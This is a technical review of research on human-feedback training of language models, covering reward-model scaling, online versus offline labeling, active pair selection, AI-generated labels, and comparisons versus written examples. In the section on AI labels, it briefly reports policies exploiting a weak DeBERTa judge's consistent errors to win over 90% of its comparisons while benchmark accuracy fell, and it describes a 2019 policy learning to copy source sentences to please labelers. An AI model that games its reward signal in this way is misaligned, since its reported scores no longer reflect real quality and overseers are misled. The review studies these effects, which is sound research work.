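Stiennon and colleagues measured a gain of about 1.1 points of accuracy per doubling of the data and 1.8 per doubling of model size. At those rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds about 3 points, and going from 160 million to 13 billion parameters adds about 11.

Gains like these can't continue indefinitely, because people disagree. Researchers on the 2020 team agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. If every comparison were equally contentious, about 84% of people would pick the more popular summary, so a perfect reward model would be right about 84% of the time. If people were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, a perfect model would be right only 73% of the time. At the same rate of improvement, a reward model with 69% accuracy, about what Huang and colleagues got from their largest, would reach this limit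 after between 4 and 14 more doublings of the data.

The relative value of data and size also varies from one dataset to another. For conversations with a helpful assistant, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, gives this rough fit:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. Doubling the data adds about twice as much as doubling the model (about 1.0 and 0.5 points, if the logarithms are natural), whereas in 2020 doubling the model added more. The Anthropic team could not find a simple formula for OpenAI's summarization data, because behavior changed so sharply between models of a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

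Researchers have since used much larger datasets to test whether more data keeps helping. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), mostly from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers. The pairs came from StackExchange, a group of websites where users vote on answers to each other's questions, and the answer with more net votes counted as the preferred one. The team tested the models on three kinds of comparison.

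More training data steadily improved predictions at every model size when one answer contained a planted error or missed the point of the question. When one answer was objectively correct, as in math or programming, the 72B model improved consistently, the 7B model improved on only some tests, and the 1.5B model on none. More data didn't help at any size when the label reflected an overall preference, whether from website users, trained annotators or GPT-4.

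Wang and colleagues suspected that style was part of the reason. Early in training, their model was right about 82% of the pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. Further training raised the second figure without lowering the first, so the model became less biased toward length. This improvement can look like a decline on a test whose judges like long answers. After the team adjusted for length and formatting, the 72B model mostly outperformed the 7B model on these tests, but more training data still did not help, so style explains only part of the result.

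Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *Skywork-Reward-V2* how much a reward model depends on the quality of its labels. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking them. In a test on an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model they started with, while adding checked pairs kept improving it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs had a higher average score across six benchmarks than the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

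Many of the discarded labels seem to have been backwards. When Liu and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in discarded pairs and added them to the training data, the 8B model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. AI models had helped decide which pairs to discard, so part of the improvement might have come from benchmarks that favor the same kinds of answers as those models. But accuracy also rose from 77.3% to 79.8% on a benchmark of human votes from Chatbot Arena.

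Model size still helps in roughly the way the 2020 results suggested. Among the Skywork reward models built on Qwen3, the benchmark average rose from 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 at 8 billion, or about 2.2 points per doubling. The gain per doubling shrank from about 2.9 points at the small end to 1.5 at the large end. The benchmarks differ from the 2020 test, so the similarity of the figures may be a coincidence, but larger models did better in both cases. The old claim that more comparisons help holds only if the labels are good and measure the same thing as the test.

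### Better reward models and better policies

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, studied how much of this improvement carries over to the policy. They trained policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters, much larger than those in the simulations of overoptimization. They trained their reward models on preference labels for ordinary chat and right-or-wrong labels for math and programming.

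With a 32B reward model, reinforcement learning improved the 9B policy's average score on reasoning tests by 4.4% but the 200B policy's by only 1.9%. The 200B policy started out better, so it had less room to improve. Gao and colleagues had seen the same pattern with much smaller policies. A larger reward model helped a little. With four sampled answers per prompt, the average score over five benchmarks rose from 50.7 before reinforcement learning to 52.3 with a 9B reward model and 53.5 with a 32B one. But on AlignBench, a test of general answer quality, policies trained with the smaller reward model did better. Hou and colleagues suggested that the larger one had fitted the noise in people's preferences.

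The team also collected more than 200,000 prompts for training the policy. During training on these prompts, the learned reward kept rising, but scores on most reasoning tests leveled off early. The reward model scored the answers, so the extra prompts required no new human judgments. The plateau therefore indicates how much improvement a given reward model can support, not how many labels are needed. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell as the share of newly collected training prompts rose from 10% to 20% and then 50%, and attributes the decline to a scarcity of good prompts.

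Hou and colleagues had 11,000 math questions with up to 40 solutions each. For the same total number of solutions, they got a better reward model by using more questions than by using more solutions per question. A developer who can afford 100,000 labels should probably spread them over many prompts.

### Before training or during it

Christiano and colleagues tested offline labels by collecting them all at the start of training, when the policy was still acting almost at random. The reward model had no examples of competent behavior and learned only part of the goal. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies never ended. This comparison is more reliable than those that used human labels because the labels were synthetic and the team averaged several runs.

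In the 2019 experiments, collecting labels online rather than offline made no difference for text style. Labelers preferred the offline policy to the online one 50% of the time for cheerfulness and 48% for description. For summaries, they preferred the online policy, but the paper gives two figures for Reddit posts, 71% in the introduction and 64% in the table of results. For news articles, the table gives 65%.

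Either figure is a clear majority of about a thousand posts, but each policy came from one training run. In the same table, the 30,000-label model beats the 60,000-label model 60% to 40%, so chance differences between runs could explain much of a 64% win rate. Ziegler and colleagues warned that the online version's advantage on ROUGE might be "largely noise".

Later comparisons have more evidence behind them, but they often confuse fresh outputs with fresh labels. PPO with a fixed reward model trains on fresh outputs without fresh labels, since the policy keeps generating new answers but people don't judge them. Basic DPO uses neither. Comparing PPO with DPO therefore tests the value of fresh outputs but provides little evidence about when people should do their labeling.

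That value appears small when all else is equal. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) summarizes earlier comparisons in which PPO was only about 1% ahead of DPO on average when both trained on the same data, though PPO could gain around 10% from a gold reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also puts DPO "a hair behind" and adds that the data often matters far more than the algorithm.

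The gap is larger when the judgments are also fresh. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compares online and offline training at matched distances from the starting policy, and online training generally reached much higher peak performance. Offline training did better when its data resembled the starting policy's own outputs. This fits the 2017 explanation that the trouble came from judging behavior unlike what the policy would later produce.

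Labels don't need to be perfectly up to date, however. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) tests semi-online DPO, in which the model that writes the training answers is updated only occasionally. It performed nearly as well as fully online DPO, which clearly beat offline DPO, both on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks without them.

These results support Ziegler and colleagues' advice to collect labels in batches. Their online system had to collect labels, retrain the reward model and train the policy at the same time, so a bug in any part stopped the whole system. Labels also had to come back quickly, so bad ones were hard to catch before the reward model learned from them. The early claim that labelers should see the policy's current outputs still holds for tasks where those outputs change a lot, but collecting labels in batches can provide most of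 the benefit.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Labelers' time might be better used if they judged only the most informative pairs, an approach known as active learning. Christiano and colleagues sent labelers the tenth of candidate pairs on which their reward networks disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. In *B-Pref*, the same idea helped on the harder walking task.

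In theory, comparisons between outputs with similar scores are the most informative. Fisher information, a standard measure of how much a label reveals about the gap in scores, is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that one output wins. It is 0.25 for an even match and 0.045 when the scores differ by 3. But labelers are also least consistent on close calls, so the pairs that look most informative may get the noisiest labels.

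*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested active learning in online DPO with language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The method kept the prompts for which the policy was least certain what to write, then picked the answer pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implied reward. The labels came from AI judges, including reward models and versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.

Random selection did as well as the active method. With the 1.7B model, the active method had no significant advantage under any of three judges, and it did worse under GPT-5-mini. It also took about 20 times as long per cycle of labeling and training. Oh et al. think that a modern model's own answers are varied and relevant enough for it to learn well from a random sample.

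Active selection did make the weakest model more stable. In the harmlessness task, training on random pairs lowered the average benchmark accuracy of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, by about 10 to 12 points under two of the judges. The drop varied widely between seeds, with some runs collapsing and others staying fine. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The team tested only one selection method, so the negative result may not extend to others.

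Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got much better results with a different setup in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families wrote answers. A group of small reward networks estimated each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. Two new selection methods then picked a pair in which one answer was probably much better than the other, and an AI judge compared them. Models trained on the resulting datasets did as well as or better than models trained on standard ones, with as little as one-sixth of the labeled data.

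The two new methods outperformed one that picked the most uncertain pairs, which was the closest to the 2017 approach. Melikidze and colleagues drew on the idea that a large difference in quality makes a good training example, even if neither answer is outstanding. Their goal was to build a useful training set rather than to estimate the reward accurately. A label on such a pair may add little to what the reward networks already predicted, but it gives the policy a clear contrast to learn from.

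Both teams favored pairs with large expected differences, so that alone can't explain why only one succeeded. The most likely reason is that their answers came from different sources. Thirty models of very different ability produce a wide range of answers, and a random pair from that pool may provide little information. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, a single policy wrote every answer, so there was less to gain from choosing pairs carefully.

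Results with real people are scarcer. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) proposes an active method that learns efficiently from a synthetic oracle on most of its control tasks. With crowd-sourced human labels, neither this method nor the alternatives learned the reward well, and no active version beat its random counterpart. The researchers designed the method for a single annotator and left multiple annotators to later work.

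The largest claimed reduction in labels comes from combining fresh labels with active selection. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated both the reward model and the policy as labels arrived, and used the reward model's estimates of its own uncertainty to choose what to ask next. With Gemma models, this matched offline training on 200,000 labels using fewer than 20,000. Other changes also contributed, including a small positive nudge added to every reward, so the tenfold reduction can't be credited entirely to timing or selection.

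Asghari and colleagues expect the saving in labels to grow to a thousandfold, with a million online labels matching a billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation, and it requires predicting how offline training would perform with 5,000 times as many labels as in the measured comparison. Ratios like this also make the difference in quality seem larger than it is. If each doubling of the labels adds 1.1 points to a reward model's accuracy, ten times as many labels add about 3.7 points, and a thousand times as many add about 11. When accuracy rises this slowly with more labels, as the logarithmic bound also implies, a modest improvement in method has the same effect as a very large increase in labeling.

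### Labels from AI models

Most of these recent experiments used no new human labels. In 2023, a Google team led by Harrison Lee found that, for summaries and simple dialogue, people liked the outputs of policies trained on an AI model's preferences about as much as those of policies trained on human preferences. Datasets such as UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated other models' answers, then became standard training material for open models.

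Some developers don't use a judge at all. In one method, they take an answer from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and one from a version with 0.6 billion, and assume that the larger model's answer is better. Melikidze and colleagues report that the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used this approach successfully, but found in their own tests that it worked only with DPO. It also can teach a preference only if the larger model already satisfies it better than the smaller one.

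Liu and colleagues compared human and AI labelers more directly, by using each to filter the same public preference data. Human filtering raised the resulting reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by AI judges alone raised it by only 0.1 points, which could be chance. When the AI judges first saw similar examples that people had labeled, the score was 0.9 points higher than with AI judges alone.

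A second experiment suggests that the advantage came from how people worked. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The team had found differences of up to 0.6 points between its three batches of data before the test, so this gain may mean nothing. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators had AI-written notes on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 points when they also followed the full procedure, which had them look up facts with a search engine and get an AI model to run any code.

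Quick human judgments were hardly better than AI ones, and the best labels came from people who used AI tools to check their work. For the final dataset, people labeled a small core of examples, and AI judges and reward models then used these labels to sort through tens of millions of pairs without further human help. The result for AI judges working alone is likely out of date, because Liu and colleagues could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models of 2025 for large-scale labeling, and models have improved greatly since.

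A weak AI judge can do more harm than a noisy human one, because its mistakes are consistent and the policy can learn to exploit them. Oh and colleagues included DeBERTa, a small, older language model, as a judge for this reason. Some policies trained on its preferences beat their starting model more than 90% of the time when DeBERTa was the judge, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. The number of comparisons is no longer the main constraint with AI labels, since a developer can buy a million of them, but they will all share the judge's systematic errors.

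### A narrow task and a general assistant

The small label counts from 2017 and 2019 came from tasks with simple goals. The robots' true scores were short formulas built from distances, positions and speeds, so 700 comparisons only had to convey something like "move right and don't fall over". In the style tasks, GPT-2 already largely knew what qualities such as cheerfulness look like in text, so the comparisons only had to indicate which quality to aim for. Ziegler and colleagues pointed to earlier evidence that language models can learn to recognize positive and negative text from very few labeled examples.

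Preferences carry over between subjects to a surprising degree. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on 800,000 pairs from all of StackExchange and another on pairs from its mathematics site alone. The first agreed with human votes from Chatbot Arena 62.8% of the time and the second 62.9%. Such transfer matters because a good answer looks different when an assistant answers a medical question, fixes a program, declines a dangerous request or writes a condolence letter. If each kind of request needed its own 5,000 labels, the total would soon run into the millions.

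Training a model first on general preference data can also replace some task-specific labels. Wang and colleagues started with their 7B model, already trained on the forum votes, and trained it further on HelpSteer2, a set of about 7,000 careful human comparisons, and separately on a set of 800,000 comparisons. They then repeated both runs without the forum votes.

| Training data for the 7B reward model | Spotting flawed answers | Predicting Chatbot Arena votes |
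|---|---|---|
| 7,000 comparisons | 78.9% | 63.3% |
| Forum votes, then 7,000 comparisons | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| 800,000 comparisons | 83.4% | 66.2% |
| Forum votes, then 800,000 comparisons | 85.7% | 66.8% |

A model trained on 15 million forum votes and then 7,000 labels was better at spotting flawed answers than a model trained on 800,000 labels without the votes. The model with 800,000 labels was still better at predicting what people prefer overall. Counting only the 7,000 labels leaves out the votes, which were free to the researchers only because website users had cast them for other reasons. Label counts for modern models are misleading in the same way whenever the starting model has already learned from other people's preferences.

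None of these experiments establishes how many labels a general assistant needs, which is hard to determine partly because its users want different things. A 2026 survey of the statistics of preference learning, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes methods that choose the annotator along with the question, since the value of an answer depends on who gives it. Almost anyone can judge whether a robot is moving to the right as intended. For an assistant, a million more comparisons from the same few hundred people would mostly show more precisely what those people like.

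## Human judgments of feedback-trained outputs and human-written references

The early claim about imitation combines two claims. The first is that people prefer the outputs of a model trained on comparisons to the human-written texts in a dataset. The second is that comparisons are better training data than human-written examples. Either can be true without the other. A model trained only to imitate can write better texts than careless people do, and comparisons can be the better training data for a task that people still do better than any model. The early experiments include examples of both situations.

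### The 2020 win rates

In the main test by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers compared model summaries of Reddit posts with the summaries the posters had written themselves. They preferred the summaries from a 1.3B policy trained on human comparisons 61% of the time, and those from a 6.7B policy trained the same way about 70% of the time. A model ten times as large as the 1.3B policy, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, was preferred 43% of the time.

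A perfect imitation of the references would win about half the time, so 43% is a respectable result for imitation. The policies trained on comparisons had an advantage because their labelers followed the researchers' criteria, as the judges did, while the imitation models learned only from what Reddit users wrote. Learning what people want is the purpose of training on comparisons, but better examples might have taught the imitation models some of this too.

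Labelers also tended to prefer longer summaries, so the policies trained on comparisons learned to write near the upper limit of the references' range of 24 to 48 tokens. To correct for this, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice from which policies had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero, to estimate the win rate at equal length, lowered the 6.7B policy's win rate by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the imitation model of the same size. The regression assumes that extra length helps every policy equally, but the 6.7B policy also beat that model at every length the team examined.

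Labelers separately rated summaries on a scale of 1 to 7. The 6.7B policy got the top overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for the imitation model. It improved most on coverage, which is how much of the post's important information the summary includes.

The references were weak on coverage partly because Reddit users wrote them for people who could see the whole post, whereas labelers judged how well a summary would inform someone who could see nothing else. In one example, a young man asks for tips before his first ever date and mentions that he once had a girlfriend for three years without going on a date. His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which a stranger would take to mean that he is dating again after a breakup. The policy's summary describes it as his first ever date.

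The 2020 results therefore support the claim about outputs, at least when they are compared with this kind of reference. They don't settle the claim about training data, because the team could not afford to have its labelers write an equally large set of careful example summaries.

### Copied sentences and quick approval

A win rate is only as reliable as the judges. The 2019 win rates were much higher than those from 2020, although the 2019 model was smaller. Labelers preferred summaries from the policy trained on 60,000 labels to the human-written references 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, which Ziegler and colleagues found worrying.

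The policy had mostly learned to copy. About 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries came word for word from the source. Labelers preferred the source's first three sentences to the policy's summaries 55% of the time for Reddit posts and 60% for news.

The policy copied selectively. Its summaries began with the first three words of the post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". But GPT-2 without fine-tuning also skipped greetings, so the policy may have learned nothing from the reward model beyond copying.

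Copying has a real advantage, since a sentence lifted from an article is usually still true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind for statements that the source didn't support:

| Model | Accurate Reddit summaries | Accurate news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Imitation of references | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then 60,000 labels | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
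| 60,000 labels only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The policy that learned to imitate before it was trained on labels copied far fewer whole sentences (6% for Reddit and 30% for news), but it often paraphrased badly, for instance by swapping people's names. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and repetition but did not mention copying, so a policy that copied was, to that extent, doing what the researchers had asked for.

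Ziegler and colleagues doubted that this was the whole explanation, because labelers also preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. They suspected that labelers were saving time by mainly looking for copying, since checking whether a sentence appears in the source is faster than reading the source carefully enough to check a paraphrase. Because labels arrived continuously, the team did not catch the problem in time.

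The 2020 experiment supports this suspicion for Reddit posts. The 2019 labelers had preferred a post's first three sentences to its reference summary 97% of the time, but the better-trained labelers of 2020 rated such copied openings poorly. The references had also improved, because the 2020 team removed very short ones, which were often bad. For news articles, though, the 2020 labelers still preferred the first three sentences to the references. Poor labeling can't easily explain that result, and poor references turned out to be much of the reason for it.

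### How the 2020 team raised agreement

In 2019, the researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of choices, but with the hired labelers on 46% for Reddit summaries and 38% for cheerful text. In 2020, labelers and researchers agreed 77% of the time. The 2019 and 2020 rates aren't directly comparable, because guessing would produce 25% agreement when labelers pick the best of four texts, as in 2019, and 50% when they choose between two, as in 2020.

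A simple correction is to divide the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Who agreed | Observed | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with each other, 2019 | 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Researchers with labelers, Reddit summaries, 2019 | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Researchers with labelers, cheerful text, 2019 | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
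| Researchers with each other, 2020 | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Researchers with labelers, selected pairs, 2020 | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Researchers with labelers, all training data, 2020 | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |

By this measure, the researchers agreed with one another no more in 2020 than in 2019, so the judgments had probably not become easier. Labelers' agreement with the researchers did improve, to about the level of the researchers' agreement with one another. The correction is rough because the two projects compared different texts, and some pairs are harder to judge than others.

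Much of this came from training and feedback. During a paid trial, new labelers sometimes saw the researchers' choice and the reason for it right after making their own. After the trial, 10 to 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the team could see who disagreed with whom and discuss those cases with the labelers, sometimes by video call.

The 77% figure applies to pairs of summaries from a single 1.3B model, for which the team had the most labels from researchers. Across the training data, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to 85% for the best labelers on the easiest ones. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, so much of the disagreement came from people overlooking things or weighing them differently, which they could resolve by talking.

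Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually preferred to use the same effort to label three different comparisons. Discarding uncertain labels, or labels from less consistent labelers, generally did not improve the reward model.

High agreement shows only that labelers apply the researchers' standard, which may itself be wrong. Labelers who all took the same shortcut would also agree closely with one another.

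### Weak references in news datasets

The news summaries in the early experiments came from CNN/Daily Mail, a dataset whose "references" are the bullet-point highlights that the two news sites print beside their articles. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate several kinds of summary of these articles from 1 to 7:

| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
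| 6.7B policy trained on Reddit comparisons | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model imitating the news references | 300 | 5.40 |
| News references | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a Google model, imitating the news references | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Most of the advantage of the first three sentences came from their length. A regression predicted that they would score 5.68 if they were as short as the references, only slightly above the references' 5.54. But a summarizer that only copies the opening should not even match human summaries.

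The team therefore examined 143 of the labelers' judgments. In 20 cases, labelers had rated the opening sentences at least 3 points above the reference; in 7, they had rated the reference at least 3 points higher. Of the 20 references in the first group, 13 left out a key point of the article, often because highlights are written for someone who has already read the headline. Ten of the 20 contained information that did not appear in the article, which labelers could only treat as invented. The 2019 labelers may therefore have had better reasons for rejecting news references than Ziegler and colleagues thought.

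T5 learned by imitating the references, yet it scored higher than they did at almost the same length. This is possible because a model that picks the most probable wording avoids many of the errors that individual writers make. A win rate above 50% against the references therefore doesn't prove that a model needed training on comparisons.

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) tested how useful such references still were for training. A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions summarized 100 recent CNN articles and 100 from the BBC. So did BRIO, a leading model trained on news references, and T0, a model trained on many tasks including summarization. Three readers judged the summaries of each article and could name more than one as the best. By majority vote, GPT-3 was best on 58% of the CNN articles, BRIO on 36% and T0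 on 8%. On the BBC articles, GPT-3 was best on 57%, T0 on 30% and BRIO on 20%.

ROUGE would have ranked the models in nearly the opposite order. On BBC articles from a standard dataset, BRIO scored 41 on one version of ROUGE and GPT-3 scored 21. The references in that dataset are the articles' first sentences, so a model could score well by predicting how BBC articles open. Goyal and colleagues did not commission better references, and they thought a model trained on a large set of good summaries might still beat GPT-3.

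For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) hired six experienced freelance writers to write reference summaries of around 50 words. They paid the writers $4 an article for 12 to 15 minutes of work. Crowdworkers then rated the summaries for faithfulness to the article, and for coherence and relevance on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Source of the summary | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
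|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 (175B) | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The model looked far better than the human-written dataset references but about equal to paid freelance writers. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, six annotators were evenly split overall between the model and the freelancers. They hardly agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Most of the disagreement was a matter of taste, since each annotator consistently leaned toward either the model or the writers.

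The model copied much more than the freelancers did. The passages it took from an article averaged 12 words, compared with 2 for the freelancers. One annotator had also written summaries for the study, mostly in their own words, yet preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. People may therefore accept copying for reasons other than laziness, and the examples they write can differ from what they like to read.

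Poor references can also make a capable model worse. When Zhang and colleagues showed the same GPT-3 model five BBC references before asking for a summary, the share of faithful summaries dropped from 97% to 77%. By 2025, some researchers had stopped using the dataset references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) scores small models against summaries written by larger ones, and cites an earlier finding that people preferred such summaries to freelancers' summaries up to 84% of the time.

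For short news summaries, the claim about outputs now holds against summaries by competent paid writers as well as scraped text. But these studies can't show that training on comparisons caused the result, because OpenAI had not published exactly how it trained the GPT-3 models that Goyal, Zhang and their colleagues used. Huang and colleagues' open replication of the 2020 work used the original Reddit references, so its high win rates, like those in the original, come from comparison with weak references.

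### Competing with people who do the same task

Nakano and colleagues used a better reference, comparing their question-answering model's answers with those of their own contractors, who had used the same text-based browser and followed very similar criteria. The best version, best-of-64 with a 175B model, won 56% of these comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. Against the highest-voted answers on Reddit, it won 69%.

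The 13-point difference shows how much a win rate can depend on which answers the model's are compared with, though the judges differed too. For the Reddit comparison, the team hired new contractors, gave them much shorter instructions and removed the model's citations. Nakano and colleagues trusted the 56% result more because many Reddit questions had received only a few hasty answers, claims without sources were hard to check, and the difference in style could reveal which answer came from Reddit.

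Models were still clearly worse than people at summarizing whole novels. Wu and colleagues had two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, write a summary, and rate the other labeler's summary and those of several models from 1 to 7. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and over 15% scored a 5, but its average was far below that of the human summaries. Many of the model summaries read like a list of events and missed what connected them. Policies with 175 billion parameters still did much better when trained on comparisons than when trained only on examples.

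### Equal effort on examples and comparisons

The policies that summarized whole books had trained on much more data than the imitation models, so Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of data fairly in a separate experiment, using a 6B model and the simpler task of summarizing a single passage. The same trained labelers produced both kinds of data, which removed the problem of careless references.

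A policy trained on 5,000 examples and then 5,000 comparisons was about as good as one trained on 10,000 examples. A policy trained on 10,000 of each was clearly better than one trained on 20,000 examples. By then, adding examples had begun to bring little improvement, while comparisons were still helping.

Comparisons also took a third as long to collect as examples, so the 5,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons took as much labeler time as about 6,700 examples. That is a third less than the 10,000 examples that gave similar quality. This is the best early evidence for the claim about training data, because it comes from a test that Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to run. The error bars, however, cover only chance in the ratings, not differences between training runs. Every policy also started with at least 5,000 examples, so the result supports using comparisons as a second stage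 but doesn't show that they can replace examples.

The results on web-assisted answers allow a rougher check. Labelers preferred best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's answers 68% of the time, and preferred answers from a policy trained by reinforcement learning to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues warned that the second gap was much larger before they properly tuned how many times the imitation model trained on the examples and how randomly it sampled words.

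Even the remaining gap isn't adjusted for labeler time. The contractors made about 6,200 demonstrations at 15 minutes each, or 1,550 hours, and about 21,500 comparisons at 10 minutes each, or 3,600 hours. Spending all that time on demonstrations would have produced about 3.3 times as many. Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the imitation model's score by about 0.13 on the reward model's scale, so 3.3 times as many should add about 0.22. That increase corresponds to winning 56% of comparisons with the original imitation model, close to the 58% from reinforcement learning.

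Matching the 68% from best-of-64, a lead of 0.75 points, would take more than 50 times as many demonstrations (almost six doublings). This estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, and best-of-64 also needs 64 times as much computation for each answer. But the estimate suggests that comparisons were worth collecting on this task mainly because they allowed the team to choose among many answers.

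### A few good examples, then comparisons

*LIMA* (2023) became the best-known argument for training on examples. It fine-tuned LLaMA, an open model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. People tended to prefer the result to Alpaca 65B, which was trained on 52 times as many examples. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still uses LIMA to illustrate how a few good examples can teach more than many poor ones.

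LIMA showed that the quality of examples matters a great deal, but not that comparisons are unnecessary. Its answers were generally worse than those of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and those models differed from LIMA in too many ways to tell how much of the gap came from preference training. The training set also had only 13 safety-related examples. LIMA sometimes refused openly dangerous requests, but it was more likely to give an unsafe response when the harmful intent was implicit.

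Two years later, *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) directly tested different ways of dividing the same budget between examples and comparisons, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 training items. The study took more than 1,000 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters and four tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school math problems. The models first imitated the examples and then learned from the comparisons with DPO.

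With fewer than about 1,000 items, using only examples worked best. With more items, a growing share of comparisons gave better results, and three comparisons for every example often worked well. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 items, a quarter of them examples, did as well as 20,000 items, three quarters of them examples.

In the Reddit task, the examples were summaries that users had written of their own posts, and their faults could have given comparisons an unfair advantage. But the pattern was the same in math, where OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced both the examples and the comparisons, so weak examples can't be the only reason comparisons helped.

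Using no examples worked badly, particularly in math. The untrained models often gave an answer without any working, and DPO penalizes a policy for moving far from its starting point, so they were slow to learn step-by-step solutions. Spending less than a tenth of the budget on examples fixed this and improved scores on analytical tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%. The researchers also read 50 of the responses and found that 10,000 comparisons encouraged some reasoning but did not teach the required format.

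These results agree with the book experiment on passages. Examples are a good way to show a model what kind of answer people want, and comparisons become more useful once it can produce that kind of answer. Raghavendra and colleagues assumed that an example and a comparison cost the same. If examples take people three times as long to produce as comparisons, as they did for Wu and colleagues, the case for comparisons is stronger. The study covers only models below 10 billion parameters and fixed sets of comparisons, so we can't tell from it what mix of examples and comparisons would be best for a frontier model that trains on its own newly generated outputs.

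### Examples from other models

In 2020, people had to write good examples because no model could. Developers can now have another model write them, which changes what a labeling budget can buy.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and model-made data at equal cost. An open 8B model wrote pairs of answers, and a 32B model judged each pair 32 times. The majority verdict decided which answer was preferred. A summarization pair made this way cost about 2 cents. For human data, the team assumed $1.30 a pair, based on what an earlier project had paid crowdworkers, so $100 would buy 76 human comparisons or more than 5,000 synthetic ones. The team trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to imitate the preferred answer in each pair, then trained them on the pairs with DPO.

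For summarization, the human data were the comparisons that OpenAI had collected in 2020. Models trained on them never matched those trained on synthetic data, even with $13,000 worth of human comparisons. With Meta's Llama 3.1, the best model trained on human comparisons beat the test set's preferred summaries 59% of the time, and the best one trained on synthetic data beat them 72% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 beat them 41% of the time before any training. Training on 230 human comparisons cut this to 20%, and it took about 6,000 to get back to 41%.

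The age of the candidate summaries is a likely reason for the poor results, which do not show that people are bad judges of summaries. More than half of the 2020 pairs contain only summaries written by OpenAI's models of that time, which had at most 6.7 billion parameters. A modern model that imitates the winners is often imitating a weaker model, no matter how well the labelers chose. Banerjee and colleagues did not test this explanation by having people judge new summaries.

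On helpfulness, where one set of human comparisons was much more recent, human labels did better than synthetic ones. Synthetic data brought most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then leveled off. Human data took far more spending to start improving the model, but at $13,000 it produced a better model than the best synthetic run in two of three cases. Mixing the two sources did not combine their advantages.

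An AI judge decided all these contests, and it may share some preferences with the AI judge that labeled the synthetic pairs, though the two came from different companies. The 2-cent price also excludes the cost of building the models that wrote and judged the answers, including any human examples and comparisons used to build them. A developer who can download those models doesn't pay that cost, but a frontier developer has no stronger model to imitate and still needs a source of better judgments.

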